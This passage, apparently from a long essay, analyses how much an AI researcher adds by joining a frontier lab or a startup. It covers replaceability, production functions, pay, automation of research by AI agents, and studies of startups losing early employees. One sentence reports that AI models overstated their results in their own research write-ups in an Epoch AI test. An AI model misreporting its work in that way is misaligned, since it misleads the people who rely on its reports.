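Labs also have to replace people who leave. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found two-year retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. 宁 reports a median tenure of only 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers, but fast hiring could produce that figure even if few of them leave. If a research staff grew steadily by 150% a year and nobody left, the median tenure would be about 0.76 years.

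At a fast-growing lab, p is easy to overestimate. Someone else will probably start within a few weeks of the researcher declining, but if the lab would have hired that person anyway, it still ends the year with one researcher fewer. She could ask the hiring manager whether the lab would hire two people as good as she is if it met both this month. A yes suggests a low p, and "we only have budget for one" suggests a high one.

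The fastest-growing labs seem to lack people above their hiring bar more than they lack posts, so p may be well below 1 for a strong candidate there. It is probably higher for someone near the bar, or on a team with a fixed headcount. A startup that can afford only one hire also has a fixed headcount, but it may spend months looking for another candidate if only two or three people have the skill it needs. These conditions may not last. Some researchers worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems do more of the work of building new models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

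### Moves from one lab to another

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reports that the news sent Google's shares down by more than 5% the following Monday. Investors were judging Google's prospects against its rivals, but the field still had both researchers.

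Suppose a star would produce 10 units of work a year at either of two labs, and another researcher would produce 8 at either. The star moves from the first lab to the second, and the other researcher takes the job she left. The first lab loses 2 units and the second gains 2, so the difference between them shifts by 4, but the total stays at 18. If neither lab could find anybody else, the difference would shift by 20 and the total would still not change. A lab may therefore pay a lot for someone whose move adds nothing to the field's output, which is another reason not to treat salaries as a measure of counterfactual impact.

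Much of the movement is from one AI developer to another. Nolan reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team in about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

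But a move can still change the total. Axios reports that top researchers care about access to computing power and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, and someone who gets more of either may do better work. Departures also interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, however, and companies repeatedly pay to recruit the same people.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them. Wallstreetcn describes the "recipe" for training a model, which includes the model's size, the mix of data and the tricks that turned out to matter. A single full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a new employee who remembers which ones failed can save a company a lot of money. One headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model from scratch. When Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, he quickly helped ByteDance make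 a breakthrough in models that handle images and video, while Alibaba retained the knowledge it already had. As recipes spread, the whole industry improves, so a move between labs is closer to zero-sum for labour than for knowledge. Whether faster progress or a change in which lab leads is good depends on v.

### Following the displaced candidate

The effects of a short chain of job moves can be worked out, although 80,000 Hours called the ripple effects behind r complicated. Suppose the researcher would produce 10 units at the lab and the candidate she displaces would produce 9. Suppose also that the lab would certainly have hired him otherwise, that m·v is 1, and that o is 0. The table shows how much her impact depends on his next job.

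| What the displaced candidate does if she joins the lab | r | Her counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0 | 1 |
| Produces 3 at a startup, displacing someone who would have produced 2 there and who now does other work worth 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Produces 3 at a startup that would otherwise have found nobody | 3 | 4 |
| Produces 9 at another lab that hires everybody above its bar | 9 | 10 |

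In the second row, r is 3 − 2 + 1. A longer chain works the same way. Each move adds to r what the new arrival produces at that employer, minus what the person pushed out would have produced there. The chain ends when someone takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, or leaves the field.

Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to people who narrowly miss a job at a frontier lab. Data on where people go after leaving DeepMind is an imperfect substitute, since those people were good enough to be hired. But labs recruit from the same small pool, so someone who narrowly misses an offer from one probably has a fair chance at another lab or a startup. That makes an r of zero unlikely. It also means that a researcher who thinks a lab's work is harmful can't assume she has prevented much harm by keeping a rival candidate out, because he may do similar work elsewhere.

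A researcher's choice of employer may also have effects that don't involve vacancies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made the difference. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes him as saying that after this has happened five times "the other company gets really sick of it" and sets up a team to do the same thing. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but if it is right, a researcher who declines an offer can have a small effect on the employer she rejects by explaining why.

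### When the better lab researcher should join the startup

Now suppose the researcher also has the startup's offer, and she and the displaced candidate will each take one of the two posts. She would produce 10 at the lab or 8 at the startup. He would produce 9 at the lab but only 3 at the startup, perhaps because he is excellent at running experiments on a large cluster but does poor work without one.

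| | At the lab | At the startup |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 10 | 8 |
| The other candidate | 9 | 3 |

If she joins the lab and he joins the startup, they produce 13 units in total. If they swap, they produce 17. She should therefore join the startup, even though she is the better lab researcher and would produce more at the lab. Her lead over him is 1 unit at the lab and 5 at the startup. Economists call this comparative advantage, which means being better suited to one job than another, relative to the other people who could do them.

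The formula gives the same answer. If she took neither job, he would work at the lab and the startup's post would stay empty, for a total of 9. The total is 13 if she joins the lab, so D is 4, and 17 if she joins the startup, so D is 8.

The result depends on the lab hiring him. Suppose it does so with probability p, and he does nothing of value if it turns him down. The total is then 8 + 9p if she joins the startup, and 13 if she joins the lab and he is sure of the startup job. The startup is the better choice only if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the lab hires everybody above its bar and he clears it, he will work there whatever she does. The totals are then 19 if she joins the lab and 17 if she joins the startup, so she should go where she produces more.

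Other candidates matter too. If the startup could find a third person who would produce 7 units of work, the two employers would get 17 units in total whether the researcher joined the lab (10 + 7) or the startup (8 + 9). The choice would then depend on what the person left without a job in each case did instead.

She can't take the higher offer as a sign of where she is harder to replace. The startup should be willing to pay up to 5 units more for her than for him, and the lab only 1, but the startup may not have the money. Fore reports that the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the company's IPO price, and few ten-person companies can compete with that. She is also unlikely to know the four numbers in the table, but she can ask each employer which of her skills the other finalists lacked.

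## What one more researcher adds at a frontier lab

The comparison above assumed that the researcher would produce 10 units of work a year at the lab. In the formula, her output there is m·q. She brings q with her, but m depends mainly on how many researchers and how much research compute the lab already has.

Economists would describe the lab with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. A simple one is

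G = c·K^a·L^b

where G is the speed of research progress, K is research compute, L is the number of researchers (an average one counts as 1), and c is a constant. The exponents a and b are elasticities between 0 and 1. With 1% more researchers and the same compute, the lab progresses about b% faster. Since b is less than 1, each new researcher adds less than the one before. If b is 0.3, a lab that doubles its research staff goes only 23% faster, and its next hire adds 38% less than the next hire would have added before the doubling. Extra compute pushes m back up, because everyone can run more experiments.

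Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and b is 0.3. One more average researcher adds 0.1% to its labour, so progress speeds up by 0.03%. A year has 8,760 hours, so after a year the lab is about 2.6 hours ahead of where it would have been without her.

Both inputs are assumptions. Labs don't publish how many researchers they have, but Anthropic had a total staff of 4,155 in February 2026, according to a profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues for Contrary Research, so 1,000 researchers would be about a quarter of the company. With 2,000 researchers the answer is 1.3 hours, and with 300 it is 8.8 hours.

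The 2.6 hours is also her direct effect, before subtracting what a replacement would have contributed. If the lab would certainly have hired the next candidate in her place, losing her as its fifth-best recruit would remove only 6% to 10% of that effect, or 9 to 16 minutes a year.

### Where the 0.3 comes from

Nobody has directly measured b, the elasticity of research output with respect to researchers, at a frontier lab. The usual estimate comes from how labs divide their spending. Suppose a lab spends 30% of its research budget on people and 70% on compute. If the last dollar spent on people brought more progress than the last dollar spent on compute, the lab could go faster by moving money from compute to salaries, and should keep doing so until the two were equal. Each input's elasticity is then proportional to its share of the budget. If 1% more of everything produces 1% more research,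 b is 0.3.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out this argument and cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Using that share would make the result 2.9 hours rather than 2.6. The share may have fallen since then. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the first half of 2026, personnel made up 26% of its combined spending on people and compute. But the personnel figure includes salespeople and the compute figure includes serving customers, so the share within research could be higher or lower. Compute spending was also still growing quickly during that half-year, with $5.6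 billion of the $8.9 billion spent in the second quarter, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

This method assumes that labs know what their researchers are worth. If a lab overpays for people, the b estimated from its accounts will be too high. Cunningham and colleagues accept this and treat the shares as evidence of what a lab believes about its inputs. Because the method makes this assumption, an elasticity estimated from salaries can't show that the salaries are justified.

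A lab with a fixed budget that has balanced its spending between researchers and chips loses almost nothing if it spends a researcher's pay on chips instead of hiring her, unless she is worth more than she costs. She adds the full 2.6 hours only if hiring her doesn't reduce how much compute the lab buys.

People working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this by raising total research effort to a power of 1 or less. If that power were 0.5 and people made up a third of the budget, b would be about 0.17, and one more researcher would add 1.5 hours.

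An easier alternative is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to run this survey, among others. A researcher with an offer can ask the same question about the team she would join. An answer of "about a quarter faster" implies a b of roughly 0.3, and "10% faster" implies 0.14.

### Why the hours don't add up year after year

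In the standard economic model of research, someone who stays for ten years moves the lab forward by less than the 26 hours one might expect, because ideas get harder to find. If she helps the lab find an idea sooner, it has one fewer easy idea left to find the next year.

Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by how little computing power a lab needs to train a model of a given ability. They roughly estimate that algorithms have improved threefold a year by this measure, and that research effort has grown at about the same rate. This implies that a lab that keeps its research effort 1% higher indefinitely ends up with algorithms about 1% better than otherwise, and the gap then stays constant.

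If she keeps the research staff 0.1% larger than it would have been, the lab's algorithms therefore end up about 0.03% better. At a threefold improvement a year, algorithms improve by that much in 2.4 hours, so her lasting effect is to put the lab's algorithms about 2.4 hours ahead in total. Some researchers think algorithms improve tenfold a year. Her lead would still be about 2.4 hours at that rate, because algorithms would improve more each hour and her extra effort would improve them proportionally more.

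### Can compute replace people?

The simple production function also assumes that b stays constant however much compute each researcher has. Whether b stays constant depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, the percentage by which a lab increases compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The higher the elasticity, the more easily labs can substitute one for the other.

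Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two incompatible answers, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute was a good substitute for researchers. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the lab's best, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments of that size a lab could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

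The two versions give different results because computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments got more expensive. In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looks like labs switching to a cheaper input if compute is measured as raw computing power, but like labs being unable to do without a more expensive one if it is measured in experiments.

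The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the figures for research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were the same for every company and year, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it was. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate.

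The table shows what is at stake for a lab that starts with b = 0.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in speed from doubling the researchers | b after compute per researcher triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 4% | almost 1 |

One more hire today adds 0.03% in every row, so the researcher can ignore this debate if she only cares about her first year. The rows differ in later years. If compute is a poor substitute for people and grows faster than the staff, people become the bottleneck and each one matters more. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and staff at frontier labs two- to threefold, so compute per researcher is probably rising, but not very quickly. If experiments have to grow with the models, the number of experiments each researcher can run may not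 be rising at all.

### Judgement over a large budget

So far, we have counted a researcher who is 10% better than average as an extra tenth of a researcher, which is worth about 16 minutes a year. That estimate may be far too low for someone who decides how the lab uses its compute.

OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to a Financial Times report covered in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI financials leaked ahead of IPO*. If it had 2,000 researchers, which is a guess, that is $9.5 million each. The company expects to spend roughly $122 billion on computing power for research by 2028, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*.

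Suppose each of 1,000 researchers directs a thousandth of the lab's compute, and one of them picks experiments so well that her share of the research, compute included, yields 10% more. The lab then goes 0.01% faster and gains 53 minutes a year, over three times as much as before. If she instead leads a group that uses 5% of the compute, and she improves its results by 10%, the lab gains about 44 hours a year.

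Occasionally a single idea is worth far more. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. If a frontier lab got the same saving on its own models, it would gain about 77 days of progress at a threefold improvement a year. One such idea for every 700 extra years of researchers' work would account for the whole 2.6-hour average, so most people could be adding almost nothing and a few adding months.

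This argument is easy to overstate, though. Muon is famous because it worked, and many tricks that help small models fail on large ones. Colleagues also review expensive experiments and would probably catch some of the mistakes that a better researcher avoids. A confident researcher with poor judgement can waste a large budget. And if the lab would have put somebody else in charge of the group, only the difference between the two leaders counts. Still, the amount of compute a researcher would control may be a better guide to m than the number of people the lab employs.

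### What very high pay shows

The superstar effect can turn small differences in ability into large differences in pay. Economists have explained chief executives' pay in a similar way, but with more attention to the size of the employer. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume that a more talented chief executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars at a larger company. The largest company therefore outbids the others for the best person, the second-largest gets the second best, and so on. If w(n), S(n) and T(n) are the pay, company size and talent at rank n, then

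w′(n) = C·S(n)·T′(n)

where C is a constant and the primes stand for the change from one rank to the next. In words, the step in pay between neighbours equals the step in talent multiplied by the size of the company. Pay is the sum of all these steps, starting from the lowest-ranked company, so it can rise enormously even if the steps in talent are minute.

They found that the steps are indeed tiny. If the 250th-ranked company replaced its chief executive with the best one, its value would rise by only 0.016%, yet the best chief executive earned over 500% more than the 250th. Between 1980 and 2003, chief executives' pay in the United States rose about sixfold, and so did the value of large companies. Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, used a similar model and also found that differences in pay came mostly from differences between companies, while differences in ability had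 relatively little effect on shareholders.

Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading, and 0.016% of that is about $200 million. So even nine-figure pay doesn't require a researcher to be much better than the next best.

A researcher who would use a lab's research budget 0.1% better than the runner-up is worth $10 million a year more than the runner-up to a lab with a $10 billion annual budget, and $1 million more to a lab with $1 billion. If these two labs bid for her, the larger one only has to outbid the smaller, so her extra pay could be anywhere between those figures. If another lab also has $10 billion, the bidding should push it close to $10 million. A startup with a budget of $20 million would gain only $20,000 a year from the same 0.1% improvement, however important its work is.

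High pay is therefore some evidence that a researcher makes a large lab a lot of money. But the model assumes that employers can recognize talent, and hiring tests predict performance only moderately well. Much of lab employees' wealth also comes from a rise in the share price after they joined, so it is weak evidence of what each of them contributed.

The history of executives' pay also fits the theory poorly. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, found that pay hardly rose between the 1940s and the 1970s, although companies grew much larger. Some economists think executives' influence over their own boards explains more of the later rise than matching does. Researchers don't have that influence, so the matching model may explain their pay better than it explains the pay of executives, for whom it was designed.

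### When a rival finds the same thing

Ideas can be replaceable, just as people can. Suppose a researcher discovers a technique that saves the industry $100 million of compute a year for five years. Her direct impact looks like $500 million, but if another lab would have published the technique three months later, the field gains only three months of use, worth $25 million. The same reasoning applies if a colleague at her own lab would have found it, and a colleague may be the most likely person to do so.

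In autumn 2026 two pairs of results showed how short the interval between two labs' discoveries can be. On October 26 OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of its own models had found the core of a refutation on October 16. On November 23 both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic's proof came out first, and OpenAI's followed the same day (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). If either company had failed, the result would apparently have come only days later.

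These cases probably make ordinary research look more replaceable than it is. Both companies were using AI systems of similar ability to work on famous problems. A company with a finished proof also has good reason to publish it as soon as a rival does, so the release dates may be closer together than the discoveries were.

The gap between whole models is a rougher guide to how long a lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The leaders are closer to each other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on October 28, and three weeks later the firm ranked Google's newest release behind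 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a follower can match a score by a different method, or by learning from the leader's outputs, so these gaps don't show when the follower would have had any particular idea.

The interval should be much longer for a question that hardly anyone works on, or one that needs an unusual mix of skills. Someone who joins a team of three studying a neglected problem might bring a result forward by years, while someone who joins the many people trying to make the same training run 5% cheaper might bring it forward by weeks. This difference can exist within one lab, so she has reason to ask about the team and the project before comparing employers.

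### More research by AI agents

The production function so far includes only human researchers, but AI agents now do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

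How this affects the value of one more researcher depends on whether agents speed people up or replace them. An eightfold rise in code doesn't make research eight times as fast, because researchers also read, plan and interpret results. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a calculator from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, puts the overall speed-up per researcher at about 2.8 times. If everyone becomes 2.8 times as productive, including the new hire, she still supplies 0.1% of the lab's labour and still makes the lab 0.03% faster. But the whole lab is now moving faster, so that 0.03% amounts to about 37% more progress than she added before.

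Suppose instead that the lab runs agents that can do everything a researcher does, equivalent to 9,000 extra researchers. She is then one of 10,000 and adds about 16 minutes a year rather than 2.6 hours. In effect, she displaces another batch of agents rather than another person.

Most labs are presumably somewhere in between, with agents that can do some tasks and not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. When agents get cheaper to run at the tasks they can already do, the human tasks become the bottleneck. When agents get more capable, the set of human tasks shrinks. If half of research were human-only and the other half cost nothing, people could spend all their time on the human half, and one more person could get through twice as much of it. Her value may therefore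 keep rising as automation spreads, then collapse when agents learn the last few tasks. (The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could hold back progress either way.)

#### What agents still can't do

Open-ended research still seems to be mostly a human task. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

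In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the more impressive scores come from narrow tasks where success is easy to check. But two papers are a very small sample, and models have improved since July.

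The labs' own reports are mixed. Anthropic compared models' choices at decision points in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Together with the TasteVal results, these reports suggest that the judgement needed to choose between well-defined experiments is losing its scarcity value faster than the judgement needed to choose a problem or to notice that an agent's report is too good to be true.

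To see which side of that line her work falls on, a researcher could start with Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides a frontier lab's work into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgements and will soon be out of date.

She should also expect labs to try hard to automate whatever is left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, put one step on that path later than before, though. It forecast full automation of coding three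 to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups from partial automation.

#### Progress that feeds on itself

Agents can raise the value of a human researcher in another way. If she improves the lab's algorithms, the lab gets better models, which help with the next round of research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that gain came over the last 16 points of progress, each point adds about 9% to research productivity. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to about 0.6% more research effort, which improves algorithms by a further 0.6%, then another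 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original improvement. This raises the earlier estimate of a lasting lead from 2.4 hours to about 5.8 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, gives a multiplier of about 1.4 and a lead of 3.4 hours. Even these figures are on the high side, because they are calculated as if a gain in people's productivity raised all research effort, including the part that depends on compute.

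The multiplier grows without limit as each point's contribution approaches 15%, the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution has been rising. If so, a small improvement that a researcher makes shortly before the contribution reaches 15% could put the lab much further ahead than the same improvement would have a few years earlier, unless a colleague, a rival or an AI agent would soon have made it anyway.

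## What one hire adds at a startup

When a startup with ten researchers hires one more, its labour grows by 10%. With b still at 0.3, the same production function implies that the startup goes about 2.9% faster, compared with 0.03% for a lab with 1,000 researchers. After a year, the startup is nearly 11 days further ahead than it would have been without the hire, while the lab is 2.6 hours further ahead.

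The value of 0.3 for b came from how labs split their spending between people and computing power. A startup that builds an assistant for lawyers on somebody else's model runs far fewer experiments, so people presumably account for more of its progress. If b is 0.7, the eleventh person makes the startup 6.9% faster and puts it 25 days ahead.

The production function treats people as interchangeable, but in a team of ten they often aren't. One person may be the only one who can train a model, and another the only one the customers know. If the person who trains models falls ill, the company may have nothing to ship until she comes back, whereas at a lab a colleague could take over. A new hire who brings a skill the team lacks can therefore add much more than a tenth to what the startup gets done, while one who duplicates a skill will add less.

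Hiring also uses up the startup's money. Suppose ten people cost $2 million a year and the company has $3 million in the bank. It can last 18 months, or about 16 with an eleventh person on the same pay. She has to make the company roughly 10% faster for it to get as far on that money, which an average eleventh person may not manage. Startups can save cash by paying partly in shares, but a hire who doesn't help enough still makes the company more likely to close.

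### What happened when startups lost early employees

The best evidence on how much one early employee matters comes from startups where one died. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) uses US Census records on startups founded between 1990 and 2015. In about 25,000 of them, a member of the first-year team died during the startup's first six years, while aged 60 or under and still on the payroll. The study pairs each of these startups with one that had no such death but was founded in the same year and state, in the same detailed industry and with the same legal form. The remaining first-year teams were also similar in size and age. Before the deaths, the two groups were growing at about the same rate.

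In the study, a corporation's founders were the people who were there from the start and among the three best paid in the first year. For businesses with a single owner, the founders were the owner and the two best-paid employees. Everyone else on the payroll in the first year counted as an early joiner.

Losing an early joiner cut both employment and revenue by about 6% on average over the next five years. The drop was about 8% at first, and the companies still hadn't caught up ten years later. Losing somebody hired in the second year also hurt the company, but the effect faded within two to three years, much as the German firms recovered from losing a worker.

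Choi and colleagues think early joiners carry organisation capital, meaning the habits, relationships and unwritten knowledge that make one company work differently from another. Their example is Marissa Mayer, who joined Google in 1999 as a junior programmer and soon became the lead architect of its home page. If a company builds its routines around particular people in its first year, someone hired later can take over their tasks without knowing everything they knew.

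The table shows the average loss after a death for different kinds of startup.

| Who died | Employment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Early joiner, all startups in their first six years | −6% | −6% |
| Early joiner, five or fewer of the first-year team left | −10% | −9% |
| Early joiner, more than five left | −3% | −4% |
| Early joiner, industry selling mainly to businesses or government | −8% | −8% |
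| Early joiner, industry selling mainly to consumers | −4% | −4% |
| Early joiner, company aged 6 to 11 | −10% | −10% |
| Founder, all startups in their first six years | −25% | −29% |

These differences fit the explanation. In a small team, each person holds more of the company's knowledge, and a company that sells to businesses depends more on relationships with particular customers. Many AI startups are small and sell to businesses, but the rows come from separate comparisons, so the losses can't be added together.

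Choi and colleagues estimated that high-tech startups lost about 10% of employment, but this was too imprecise to distinguish from the 6% loss in other industries. They did find larger losses in industries with more graduates. The loss grew by 1.7 percentage points for every extra 10 percentage points in the share of workers with a degree.

Choi and colleagues doubt that grief explains most of the harm, though it might explain some. The harm was greater when the lost colleague had earned more before joining, and it lasted for a decade, during which many of the staff would have changed.

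#### How large is 6%?

The companies averaged about 15 employees when the death occurred, so 6% is about one job. A startup that lost an early joiner seems to have stayed roughly one person short for ten years. Some larger companies pull up that average, though. The typical company had about seven employees, and 6% of that is less than half a job. So the study doesn't suggest that an early joiner is worth several ordinary employees, though the loss lasts surprisingly long.

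The 6% leaves out some of the damage because Choi and colleagues counted a closed company as having no employees in the year it closed, then dropped it from the data. Losing an early joiner made a company 3.7 percentage points more likely to close within five years, and the companies that survived employed about 3.5% fewer people. If half the companies would otherwise have survived, the share surviving falls from 50% to 46.3%. Since the survivors are also smaller, expected employment is about 11% lower.

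### Founders

A founder's death raised the chance that a company would close within a year by 26 percentage points, compared with 2 points for an early joiner's. The difference was much smaller among companies that survived, where employment fell by 6.9% after a founder's death and 3.5% after an early joiner's. Founders seem to matter most for whether a company survives, while early joiners mostly affect its size.

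Becker and Hvide (2021), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, found a similar pattern after the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway. Small startups suffered mainly by closing. Larger ones mostly grew more slowly, and their sales fell by about 60% on average. Losing a manager who hadn't founded the company did less harm, so the disruption of changing leaders doesn't seem to explain all of the damage.

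The size of the 60% figure calls for some caution. Becker and Hvide used a mathematical transformation that can handle companies with no sales, but economists have since shown that its results can depend on whether sales are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Choi and colleagues used the same transformation in an earlier version of their study. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021), which summarizes that version, reports a 31% fall in revenue for founders and early joiners combined. A weighted average of the figures in the later version is roughly 15%.

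Choi and colleagues would count a researcher as a founder if she joined a startup on its first day and was one of its three best-paid people, even if she owned almost none of the company. This could easily happen, because AI researchers are highly paid. But many of the people they count as founders were owners, and much of the harm from losing them may come from losing the person in charge. The early-joiner figures are probably a better guide for an employee who doesn't help run the company.

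### Turning down an offer and leaving later

A researcher who turns down a startup hasn't yet built up the knowledge that the company would lose if she died after joining. The startup hires its second choice, who also arrives in the first year and has the same chance to shape how it works. If he starts immediately, the company loses only the difference in skill between them, which the earlier estimates put at 5% to 8% of her output. If her work would account for 6% of what the company becomes, the company loses 0.3% to 0.5% of that total.

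Under the production functions above, a ten-person startup that goes three months without an eleventh person would fall three to six days behind. But it could fall the full three months behind if nobody else can do an essential part of the work.

The deaths are more informative about somebody who joins a startup and then leaves. The companies in the study were on average 1.4 years old when the person died, which is about when an early employee might get a good offer from a frontier lab. Suppose our researcher would leave after 18 months, while the second choice would have stayed for five years. The startup gets slightly better work for 18 months but then loses knowledge it would have kept with the second choice, so it could end up worse off than if she had declined.

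This risk is smaller than you might infer from the 6%. Somebody who resigns can give notice, write things down and answer questions afterwards. Many early employees leave startups, so the second choice might not have stayed either. Still, a researcher who expects to leave within a year or two should count that against the startup offer, especially if she would be the only person who understands some part of the system.

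AI startups may also differ from the companies in the study, which ranged from plumbing businesses to software firms and all started before modern language models existed. Choi and colleagues expect early employees to matter less when their knowledge is easy to write down. If AI agents run most experiments and record each one, less of a company's knowledge may be in people's heads. But if a few people direct many agents, each person may be harder to do without. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

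Employment and revenue are also poor measures of research. A safety company could make an important discovery that every lab uses and never grow past ten employees. Another startup could hire hundreds of people to build something that customers would have bought from a competitor a month later.

### Whether the company gets anywhere

Most startups fail within five years, and adding 6% to a company that closes before anyone uses its work is worth very little. The direct value of an early joiner's work is therefore roughly

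share of the company's success × chance that it succeeds × value if it does

plus the value of any increase in the chance of success that is due to her. The loss of an early joiner raised the risk of closure by about 4 percentage points over five years. When the company would be very valuable if it survived, those 4 points may matter more than the effect on its size.

There don't seem to be good figures on how often AI startups in particular succeed, and many current ones are too young for anyone to know. The best recent data are about exits, the sales or stock-market listings through which investors get their money out. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026), which used figures from the data company PitchBook, reported that exits were still "few and far between" in November 2026.

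AI startups seem to be sold more often than they go public, as PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) argues. It cites press reports that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection and Amazon was in talks to buy Decart. AI startups are also buying each other. Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years*, reports that they had bought 195 other startups by early October.

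Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter for about $7 billion to $7.5 billion, according to 赵's *Stripe收购OpenRouter*. OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of AI models through a single account. Investors had valued it at $1.3 billion three months earlier, and its monthly revenue was about $13 million.

A list of sales doesn't show how likely a startup is to be sold, because it leaves out the startups that looked for a buyer and failed. It also provides little information about v.

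#### Most of the value is in a few companies

Even a good survival rate would not be enough to estimate one hire's impact, because successful startups differ so much in size. Here is an invented example for a ten-person company.

| What happens to the startup | Chance | Value if it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It closes and leaves nothing useful | 60% | 0 | 0 |
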